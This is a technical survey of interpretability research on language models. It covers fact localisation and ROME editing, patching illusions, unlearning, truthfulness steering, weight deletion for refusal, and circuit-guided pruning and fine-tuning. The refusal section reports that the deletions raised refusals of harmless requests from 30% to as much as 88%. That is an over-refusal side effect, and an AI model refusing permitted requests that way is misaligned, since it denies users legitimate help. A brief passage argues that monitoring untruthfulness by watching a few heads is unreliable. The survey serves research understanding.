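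From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention heads later copy to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one MLP layer. This matrix, W, converts the activity of the layer's neurons into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats it as a lookup table, in which a pattern of neuron activity is the key and the resulting vector is the value. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

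1. **Find the key.** Run the model on short random texts that end with "Eiffel Tower" and average the neuron activity at the last token.
2. **Find the new value.** Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that it still treats the subject as a tower.
3. **Change W.** Make the key produce the new value while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

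The last step has an exact solution. If k₀ is the Eiffel Tower's key and k is any other key, then:

new output for k = old output for k + s × (new value − old value)

s = (k₀ᵀ C⁻¹ k) ÷ (k₀ᵀ C⁻¹ k₀)

The matrix C records how the neurons' activity varies together across Wikipedia text. For the Eiffel Tower's own key, s is 1 and the new value replaces the old one completely. For a key where s is 0.05, the output moves a twentieth as far. The edit is "rank-one" because it shifts every output along the same vector, by different amounts.

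Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on essentially all the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

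Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits in the middle layers carried over best to paraphrases, peaking at layer 18. Because tracing and editing had both identified the same region, they concluded that the MLP layers there store the facts.

This reasoning combines three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
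|---|---|
| Editing this layer works | The model gives the new answer in different wordings and keeps its other knowledge |
| Editing works best at this layer | The same edit does worse at other layers |
| This layer represents the fact | Evidence about the unedited model, such as the fact disappearing however someone asks for it when the layer's contribution is gone |

ROME's scores are strong evidence that the edit works. The comparison of layers is evidence that middle layers are the best ones to edit, at least on average. Neither result directly shows where the unedited model stores the fact.

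### Does tracing predict where an edit will succeed?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the match between tracing and editing fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default. For many of the facts, however, tracing pointed elsewhere, including layers 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

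rewrite score = (probability after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

ROME's edits scored an average of 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Together, the two factors explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing once the layer was known.

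For ROME alone, this is partly a ceiling effect. When edits succeed almost everywhere, most of the variation probably comes from the last layer, and tracing has little left to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore also tested tasks and methods on which success varied more. With the Eiffel Tower as the example, the five tasks were:

- **Error injection:** make the model answer "Rome".
- **Tracing reversal:** make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject.
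- **Fact erasure:** make "Paris" less likely.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Paris" more likely.
- **Fact forcing:** make it answer "Paris" even with noise on the subject.

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT (a related method that spreads an edit over several layers), and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much of it unexplained. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing helped most when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, the task designed to resemble tracing most closely. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

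The analysis gave similar results when repeated with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other measures of success, including paraphrases. All the tests used short English prompts about simple facts.

These findings are compatible with those of Meng and colleagues, who compared averages over many facts. Suppose tracing points to layer 5 for one fact and layer 17 for another, but both are easiest to edit at layer 6. The trace averaged over many facts might still peak near the best layer for editing, even though the trace for a single fact does not help in choosing where to edit it. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject matters, and their results do not show that tracing is wrong about where the model carries information.

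### Overriding a fact without touching its source

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower builds up gradually. In an invented example, layers 10 to 14 each add 1 point of support for "Paris". An edit then makes layer 20 add 9 points for "Rome" whenever the subject is the Eiffel Tower. The model answers "Rome", although the five earlier layers still contribute 5 points for "Paris".

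On this view, many layers could hold the fact, but only some do. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with this explanation, which is that later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. Meng and colleagues had cited research with the opposite finding to support their conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable.

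Research on subspace patching gives a more detailed explanation. This method swaps values only along chosen directions, as Huang and colleagues did with distributed alignment search. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a patch can change the answer as expected even if the model doesn't normally use those directions.

They illustrate this with a network that copies its input, x, using three hidden units. The units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is:

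output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The first unit varies with x but does not affect the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero in ordinary runs. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the units from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as expected for a patch that transfers the input. But the signal travelled through the second unit, which plays no part in any ordinary run.

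A similar thing can happen in a transformer's MLP layer. In GPT-2, the matrix W maps to zero about three quarters of the directions in which neuron activity can vary. A patch can combine one of these directions, along which two prompts differ, with a normally inactive direction that changes the answer. On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues found such a patch even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

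The same effect appeared with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one learned direction from the prompt "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" made the model answer "Rome". Removing the part of the direction that W ignores eliminated the effect. Patching the layer's entire activity also had little effect, which suggests that the layer was not where the model distinguished the two landmarks.

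ROME and patching along a single direction have nearly the same mathematical form. Both add a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by the component of the neuron activations along a particular direction. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that W, the weight matrix ROME edits, maps to zero, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They also showed that each successful patch of this kind has a matching rank-one edit.

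A rank-one edit can therefore work in a layer that never stored the fact. The layer's neurons only have to respond distinctively to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and they can do so because information about the subject passes through the layer. Makelov and colleagues do not regard this as a fault in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the layer already held the fact.

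### The dispute over misleading patches

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue against calling these patches illusions, because the test for an illusion also rejects correct explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the input to the output, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction of the third unit also has a part that doesn't affect the output, because a rise in the third unit can cancel a fall in the second. The test requires removing this part, and the patch then raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would count the correct explanation as an illusion.

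Wu and colleagues also criticise Makelov and colleagues for learning each factual direction from one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Such a direction might only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts. On the indirect object task, patches in the MLP layers produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, compared with about 70% for patches in the residual stream after layer 8. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP result as a failure to find any relevant structure.

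The two groups agree about the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found a direction there that kept its effect after they removed its ignored part, and they recommend searching there because every earlier contribution at that position has to pass through it. They concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think it unlikely that this happens in every MLP layer between two communicating components.

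The objections show that an explanation can't be dismissed just because it has an ignored part, and that a direction needs testing on examples other than those used to find it. They do less to weaken the account of ROME. ROME also fits its new value to a single fact, so it is fair to compare it with a method that works for one fact at a time. The patches and the edits are also mathematically similar, whether or not anyone calls the patches illusions.

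### Targeting the mechanism that looks up facts

The strongest evidence that location matters comes from a study of unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it and format it as an answer. They expected causal tracing to tend to select the extraction components, because it measures effects on the output. Damaging those components might stop the model from answering one type of question while leaving the fact available for other types.

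The researchers studied Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In one task, the models had to forget which sport certain athletes play. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the internal state after each layer. Probe accuracy rose sharply between about layers 2 and 8, so they selected the MLP layers in that range. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they used path patching to find the MLP layers that supply information to the extraction components.

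They then fine-tuned only the selected components, choosing about the same number of parameters for the lookup, tracing and random conditions. The table shows accuracy after the models were trained to forget basketball players. Lower is better in the first two columns of results, and higher in the last.

| Components trained | Original question | Multiple choice | Other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
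| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

Training the components selected by attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching, completely removed the answer to the original question. But the model still chose the right sport 76.7% of the time when the question was multiple-choice. Training the lookup layers instead reduced this to 11.0%. Training random components is not a very informative control here, because it barely worked even on the original question. Guo and colleagues reused the learning rate they had chosen for causal tracing instead of finding one that suited random components.

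The advantage over training the whole model is much smaller. With four sports to choose from, guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so whole-model training had also removed any useful ability to pick the right answer. The lookup method did much better at replacing individual athletes' sports with false ones. Its edits carried over to multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher than that of the other methods.

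Guo and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten facts would return. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But the paper describes whole-model training, all-MLP training and both kinds of random selection as "competitive" on this test. The result is therefore stronger evidence that output tracing chose a poor target than that the lookup layers are a uniquely good one.

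Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by output tracing, they could still recover the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy, while edits to the lookup layers left the least information about it. This is partly because an edit to a late layer cannot change what earlier layers compute, so the original information remains there.

The same issue makes it hard to say how much the lookup account contributed to the sports results, because a simple rule of training the early MLP layers would have selected much the same components. A comparison with randomly chosen MLP layers does not control for depth. A closer control would be to train an equally large set of early weights that, under the lookup account, are not involved in looking up the sport.

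On the original prompts, nearly every choice of components to edit worked about equally well, much as Hase and colleagues had found. The choices differed when the researchers changed the question format or tried to restore the fact. An edit that only overrides the original fact can pass the test on the original prompts, but it may fail the other two if the fact is still stored and the model can retrieve it another way.

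### Newer tests of tracing

Later results on how well tracing identifies the best layers to edit vary, and seem to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked words. In one model, LLaDA, edits worked better at layers with higher tracing effects, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effects had fallen. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at the layers and words with higher tracing effects. These comparisons concern averages across layers, so they do not contradict the finding that tracing adds little for an individual fact.

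*Where Identity Lives* (2026) tries to make models that process images and text forget people's identities, and it includes controls for the choice of layer. Updating the MLP layers with the highest tracing effects caused substantial forgetting and preserved most other knowledge. Updating middle-ranked layers caused too little forgetting, and updating random or low-ranked layers caused more only by damaging the rest of the model's knowledge. Updating the attention layers caused almost no forgetting, even though they had a strong tracing peak. Tracing therefore helped to choose among the MLP layers but would have misled anyone using it to choose which type of component to change.

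Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact, depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Though only a few examples, these suggest one reason why a trace from a single prompt might be a poor guide to the best layer to edit.

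In all these studies, nobody knew for certain where the model had stored the facts. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) avoided this problem by inserting invented facts at known sites in Qwen2.5-7B. Its method for locating them found the right site in 17 of 18 pairs. It then compared unlearning through the model's original weights with unlearning through an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 targets. As a result, the place that stored the fact was the better place to intervene for only 17 of the 36, about what a coin toss would give, so locating a fact accurately did not help in choosing the intervention.

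In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted information in known places but found that precise targeting helped. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details but mostly missed the weights that stored them, and attacks could bring the information back. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the correct weights, it erased the details, and the erasure resisted those attacks.

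This is good evidence that changing the source can matter when the aim is to remove a fact permanently rather than just change an answer. It does not show that tracing can find the source. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's weights across nearly all the layers, so a method that ranks whole layers could not have identified them.

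## Steering, pruning and fine-tuning at chosen versus random components

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing does not show which MLP layer would be best to edit. A simpler way to check a claim about location is to repeat the intervention on randomly chosen components. If it works just as well there, its success is not evidence that researchers found the right place.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared chosen and random attention heads, starting from inference-time intervention, a published method that had made a model more truthful by editing 16 heads. Random heads did much worse than the chosen ones with the original edit, but about as well with a better edit.

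### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

The model was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's Llama-7B. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers.

To choose the heads, Wang and Veitch ran the model on questions paired with true or false answers and recorded every head's output, a vector of 128 numbers. They trained a linear probe on each head's outputs to distinguish true answers from false ones, then kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

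The original edit steers these heads while the model writes its answer. At every token, it changes each head's output as follows:

new output = old output + strength × spread × direction

The direction points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. The spread is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction. The researcher sets the strength. Wang and Veitch multiplied a score for truthfulness by a score for informativeness, so a model could not score well by declining to answer every question.

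The control used 16 random sets of 16 heads, with directions computed in the same way and a range of strengths. The probed heads scored far higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

The control used the same number of heads and the same recipe, but the recipe favours the probed heads because the same recordings determine both which heads to edit and which direction to push them in. If a head's outputs on true and false answers barely differ, its probe will be inaccurate and its direction will be mostly noise, so the random heads may have failed because they received bad edits.

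### The best edit at each location

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They used IPO, a training method that developers normally use to make a whole model prefer some answers to others. It works on pairs of answers to the same question, one true and one false, and measures how far the edit has shifted the model's preference:

shift = log(new ÷ old probability of the true answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the false answer)

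If an edit doubles the probability of the true answer and halves that of the false one, the shift is log 4, or about 1.4. Training adjusts the edit to bring the shift close to a fixed target, which discourages edits that distort the model more than necessary. Wang and Veitch tried targets from 1 to 5.

The optimised edit still adds a vector to the output of each chosen head, but training now determines the vector. Its strength also varies from token to token, depending on the outputs of the heads in that layer. This amounts to adding a small trainable term to the matrix that maps the heads' outputs into the residual stream, a technique known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

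They first let the edit use every head. This made the model almost perfectly truthful and informative, far more so than the original steering had. They treated this as the best result to expect from fine-tuning the model, although the training adjusted only the attention output matrices. They then restricted the edit to the same random sets of 16 heads as before.

| Edit | 16 probed heads | 16 random heads |
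|---|---|---|
| Original steering | More truthful answers | Often no noticeable effect |
| Optimised edit | About as good as editing every head | Often about as good as editing every head |

Editing sixteen heads might give the training too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also edited single heads. They sampled 24 at random, and for 5 of them, editing that head alone worked as well as editing every head. None of the five had an accurate probe. At that rate, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work this well on their own, although a sample of 24 is also consistent with anything from about 70 to 430.

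The other 19 heads did not match the full edit, so location still made some difference. Wang and Veitch did not establish how the five that matched it differed from the rest. A random sample of 24 would probably include none of the 16 probed heads, so the experiment doesn't show how well those heads would do alone.

According to the paper's equations, the single-head edit also isn't fully local, because it writes through one head but sets its strength using the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Wang and Veitch mention a constant strength as an alternative, but chose a variable one because it comes closer to the best possible edit. A constant strength would have been a stricter test of whether one head is enough.

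### The multiple-choice result

The optimised edit still worked slightly better at the probed heads than at random ones on one measure, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, though the advantage was smaller than with the original steering. This version scores the model on the probability it assigns to each listed answer, not on text it writes.

A model can rank a true answer above a false one and still write neither, because some other output may be more probable than both. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may have a special role in what the model "knows" but not in what it writes. They caution that the result is not rigorous evidence even for that.

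Monitoring a model for untruthfulness by watching a few heads would be reliable only if the model could not become untruthful without changing those heads. Wang and Veitch's results are evidence against that condition, because editing unrelated heads can change how truthfully the model answers. They accept that weaker definitions of localisation may be useful, but see no useful definition under which the chosen location is no better than a random one.

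### Weak and powerful interventions

A weak intervention can make a location look special because the method happens to suit it, while a powerful one can succeed almost anywhere. Later layers take whatever a head adds to the residual stream as input, and training can find an addition that produces the desired answer. Random controls at the same heads can therefore give opposite results, depending on the intervention's strength. The random control in Guo and colleagues' unlearning experiments has the same weakness as the original steering, because it used a learning rate chosen for other components.

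A more informative comparison would vary the strength of the edit and record the weakest one that works at each location. If the probed heads needed fewer training examples or a smaller added vector than other heads, that would be some evidence that they are closer to the computation the model normally uses, even if a strong enough edit could work at any head.

Deleting weights is a useful contrast because the researcher chooses only what to delete, and training cannot make up for a poor choice. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used deletion to make language models refuse harmful requests more often. They set individual rows of weight matrices to zero, and each zeroed row sets one number in a layer's output to zero. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, to trace the model's preference for complying back through the network. They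 then selected rows that promoted compliance more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones, and avoided rows that were important for ordinary text.

The control deleted the same number of rows from each layer, chosen at random. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests, with the control averaged over three random sets.

| Subject of request | Chosen rows deleted | Random rows deleted |
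|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Before any deletion, the model refused 48.8% of the hate requests and 2.4% of the legal ones, so the random deletions made it refuse less. The random rows came from the same layers as the chosen ones, which rules out that deleting any rows at the right depth would work. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen rows, because Eswar and colleagues picked the best of 36 settings for them and reused it for the control. But random rows with their own settings still produced refusal rates of only 5 to 38%.

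The deletions also harmed the model's performance on other tasks. For medical and legal requests, the method removed about 10% of the rows, which left the model unable to solve school-level word problems. For hate and crime, accuracy on those problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. On a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

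Which rows were chosen clearly mattered, but more than one set worked. Rows chosen by another attribution method, integrated gradients, also produced refusal, yet only 3 to 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were in both. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that their rows are sufficient for refusal and that random rows are not, but not that their rows are necessary. Beating a random control shows that a location has something most others lack, but other locations may have it too.

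### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller. A circuit should help with this because it identifies the parts a task needs. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using CircuitKIT, a software library from the same laboratory as the refusal study. They also tested whether a circuit's faithfulness predicts how useful it is.

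They measured patch faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted prompt. They measured ablation faithfulness by removing everything outside the circuit, for instance by setting it to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six decisions that go into an ablation, including what value to substitute and at which tokens.

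Seth and colleagues tested pruning on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered 75.5% of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ correctly. They used different methods to rank the model's heads and MLP components by importance and removed the lowest 30%. They then measured what share of the original accuracy remained, along with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity was 11 before pruning.

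| Ranking method | Basis | Accuracy retained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Estimated rise in loss after removal | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | None | 51.9% | about 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | Size of weights | 50.1% | 3,335 |
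| Wanda | Weights and typical inputs | 50.1% | about 13,000 |

Three of the five circuit methods did far better than random removal, but none did as well as Taylor, which needs no circuit. EAP-IG and CD-T were close to random on accuracy despite high patch faithfulness. Across ten ranking methods, those with higher patch faithfulness tended to retain less accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78, p = 0.010).

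This figure needs some caution because four of the ten methods retained only 50% of the original accuracy or just over. Retaining 50% means getting about 38% of the questions right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Small differences in accuracy at this level mean little but still affect a rank correlation. Some of the ten methods also do not look for circuits. IBCircuit goes against the trend, since it was both faithful and good for pruning.

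The correlation is also the most extreme result from a broader audit that Seth and colleagues cite as under review. The audit covers ten ranking methods, two models and two tasks. They say that the pruning results were qualitatively similar on a second model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and on a second task, but that the correlation changes sign between tasks. The evidence shows that a high patch faithfulness score can accompany a very bad choice of what to remove, but not that faithful circuits are bad for pruning in general.

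One likely reason is the way patching compares prompts. Edge attribution patching gives each connection a score of roughly this form:

score = (value on the clean prompt − value on the corrupted prompt) × effect of a small change in that value on the output

A component that produces the same value on both prompts scores zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. For example, a component might help restrict the model's answer to "yes" or "no", and do so equally on both prompts. A circuit without this component can still have perfect patch faithfulness, because patching does not change the component's output. But pruning would remove the component, and the model might stop giving sensible answers.

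Another of Seth and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that recovered 85% of the behaviour under patching. But when they tested the same circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, it favoured complying with harmful requests, even more strongly than the full model favoured complying with harmless ones.

The explanation can't account for all the pruning results, because EAP and EAP-GP use the same difference between prompts and still worked well for pruning. It does imply that ablation faithfulness should predict pruning results better than patch faithfulness does, since pruning also sets components to zero. But Seth and colleagues report the correlation between ablation faithfulness and retained accuracy only for quantisation.

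A control matched by layer can also reveal problems that a simple random control would miss. Eswar and colleagues removed the 30% of rows that each of several methods ranked least important in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the rows chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation raised perplexity to 830, far below the hundreds of thousands that some simpler methods produced. But removing the same number of random rows from each layer gave a perplexity of 459. The method chose suitable layers, but its choice of rows within them made the result worse. With integrated gradients, the choice of rows helped, since perplexity was 98 after removing the chosen rows and 1,301 after removing random rows from the same layers.

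### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its numbers less precisely. Seth and colleagues stored most weights with 3 bits each and used the importance rankings to choose the 5% to keep at full precision. They compared nine ranking methods on two models.

Patch faithfulness had little relation to retained accuracy (rank correlation +0.23, p = 0.55), but ablation faithfulness predicted it fairly well (+0.73, p = 0.031). Seth and colleagues suggest that removing a component's output resembles quantisation errors more closely than swapping in a value from another prompt does. That is plausible, but the evidence is only nine averages, and a rank correlation does not show how much accuracy depended on which components were protected. Protecting components according to a circuit was not significantly worse than treating all components alike, but this does not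 show that it was better.

In the fine-tuning study, Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 BoolQ questions. They updated only the 30% of components that a method ranked highest, and compared this with training a random 30% and training the whole model. Before training, the model's accuracy was 41.3% in this study's format.

| Ranking method | Top 30% trained | Random 30% trained | Whole model trained |
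|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| Taylor | 69.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

The largest gain over random selection was 3 percentage points, or 9 of the 300 test questions. Across 16 combinations of ranking method and model, the average difference was −0.1 points. Seth and colleagues report this as a null result.

Training only some components helped preserve the model's general ability, but again it did not matter which components were chosen. Training the whole model raised perplexity from 11 to between 14 and 22. Training 30% of it kept perplexity between 11 and 15, whether the components were chosen by circuit or at random. The protection came from freezing the other 70%, but without the random control it could easily have been credited to the circuit.

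Unlearning gives a similar result. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, challenge the assumption that training a limited set of parameters linked to some knowledge indicates that the knowledge has been effectively removed. Boglioni and colleagues cite this work as evidence that successful unlearning does not depend on targeting the parameters that existing localisation methods select. This is compatible with their finding that targeting the right weights helps, since existing methods mostly missed those weights.

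### Why the same circuit can help in one use and not another

Seth and colleagues explain the three results by how each intervention uses the ranking. A good ranking matters a great deal for pruning, which removes the lowest-ranked 30% of components. If the ranking wrongly puts an essential component in that group, the model loses it completely, and nothing afterwards repairs the damage.

Quantisation keeps every component but stores some less precisely. A wrongly ranked component still does roughly the same job, so the mistake does less damage than removing the component would.

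Fine-tuning can make up for a poor choice of components, because training adjusts whatever weights it is allowed to change until the answers improve. Wang and Veitch needed only one suitable head to make a model truthful, so it is unsurprising that a random 30% of the components was enough to learn a yes-or-no task. Training a much smaller share, such as 0.1%, would be a better test, because it might then matter whether the components belong to the circuit.

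The circuit also describes the model before training, and training may change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) finds that gradient-based methods are better at predicting some of the components that will be critical after an update. But EAP and EAP-IG both use gradients, and neither clearly beat a random choice here.

The choice of test may also hide differences between fine-tuning a circuit and fine-tuning a random selection of components. Seth and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on more BoolQ questions and on ordinary text. Reworded questions might reveal a difference, much as changing the question format revealed differences between choices of components in Guo and colleagues' unlearning experiments.

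### How far the results generalise

The truthfulness experiment used one model and one set of questions, and the pruning and fine-tuning tables come from one model and one task. Each intervention study in CircuitKIT also used a single random seed, so Seth and colleagues did not find the circuit again from new examples and repeat the intervention. The library can measure how much results vary between such repeats, but they have not yet reported that measure for these studies.

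Circuits may vary a lot with the prompts used to find them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that the circuits found by EAP-IG change when researchers draw a new batch of prompts or reword the existing ones. In CircuitKIT's check on six models and two tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. But each circuit contained 70% of the model's components, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54. The remaining differences could matter for pruning, where removing a few essential components may break the model.

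Other evidence suggests that faithfulness is informative about a circuit even when it is a poor guide to an intervention. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same discovery method had produced from different samples. The more faithful circuit behaved worse on new prompts in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. This test ran the circuits themselves, whereas pruning tests whether the model still works after losing its lowest-ranked components.

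## Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

In the pruning and fine-tuning experiments, a program ranked the components and nobody had to understand what they did. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested an intervention that does require this understanding. The classifier was supposed to recognise people's professions but had learned to rely on their gender. A person inspected the parts of its circuit, judged which were irrelevant to profession, and removed them, which largely stopped the classifier from relying on gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work about as well.

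### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons are hard for a person to judge in this way, because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of simpler parts:

vector = constant + a₁ × feature₁ + a₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is a fixed direction, and its activation (a₁, a₂ and so on) measures how strongly it is present. The autoencoder has many features to draw on, in this study 64 times as many as the vector has numbers, but only a small share should be active at once. It learns them by minimising this quantity over a large body of text:

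reconstruction error + λ × sum of the activations

With a higher λ, fewer features are active but the error is larger. In an invented example, the vector for "she" consists of a strong "female pronoun" feature, a weak "start of sentence" feature and an error that no feature captures. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance.

Features are easier to interpret than neurons. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of both from 0 to 100. The features that most affected the profession classifier averaged 81.5, and the neurons that most affected it averaged 36.0.

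### Circuits made of features

Each node in a sparse feature circuit is a feature or an error term. Marks and colleagues estimate each node's effect on the output much as EAP-IG does for connections, using zero as the replacement value when there is no second prompt. They keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold, then select connections in a similar way.

The first test was on subject-verb agreement in the small language model Pythia-70M. Circuits built from features explained most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison favours features, because each error term, the part of an activation that the features miss, counts as one node but can carry many kinds of information. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the circuits depended on parts that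 nobody could interpret.

### Choosing what to remove

Marks and colleagues call their editing procedure SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data, but the classifier should not use it. They tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies.

The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every example correctly using either gender or profession alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

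To build the classifier, the researchers averaged Pythia-70M's internal vectors over all the words of a biography and trained a logistic regression on the result. They then applied SHIFT:

1. **Find the circuit.** They identified 67 features that strongly affected the classifier's output.
2. **Judge each feature.** They read the texts on which it was most active and checked which words it made more likely. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. In all, they judged 55 features irrelevant.
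3. **Ablate the irrelevant features.** They set all 55 to zero.
4. **Retrain, if needed.** They fitted the logistic regression again on the same biased biographies, with the 55 features still removed.

None of these steps uses gender labels or any biography of a male nurse or female professor. The texts used to judge the features came from a general collection.

The table compares SHIFT with several alternatives on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. It should be about 50%. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier gets right least often.

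| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
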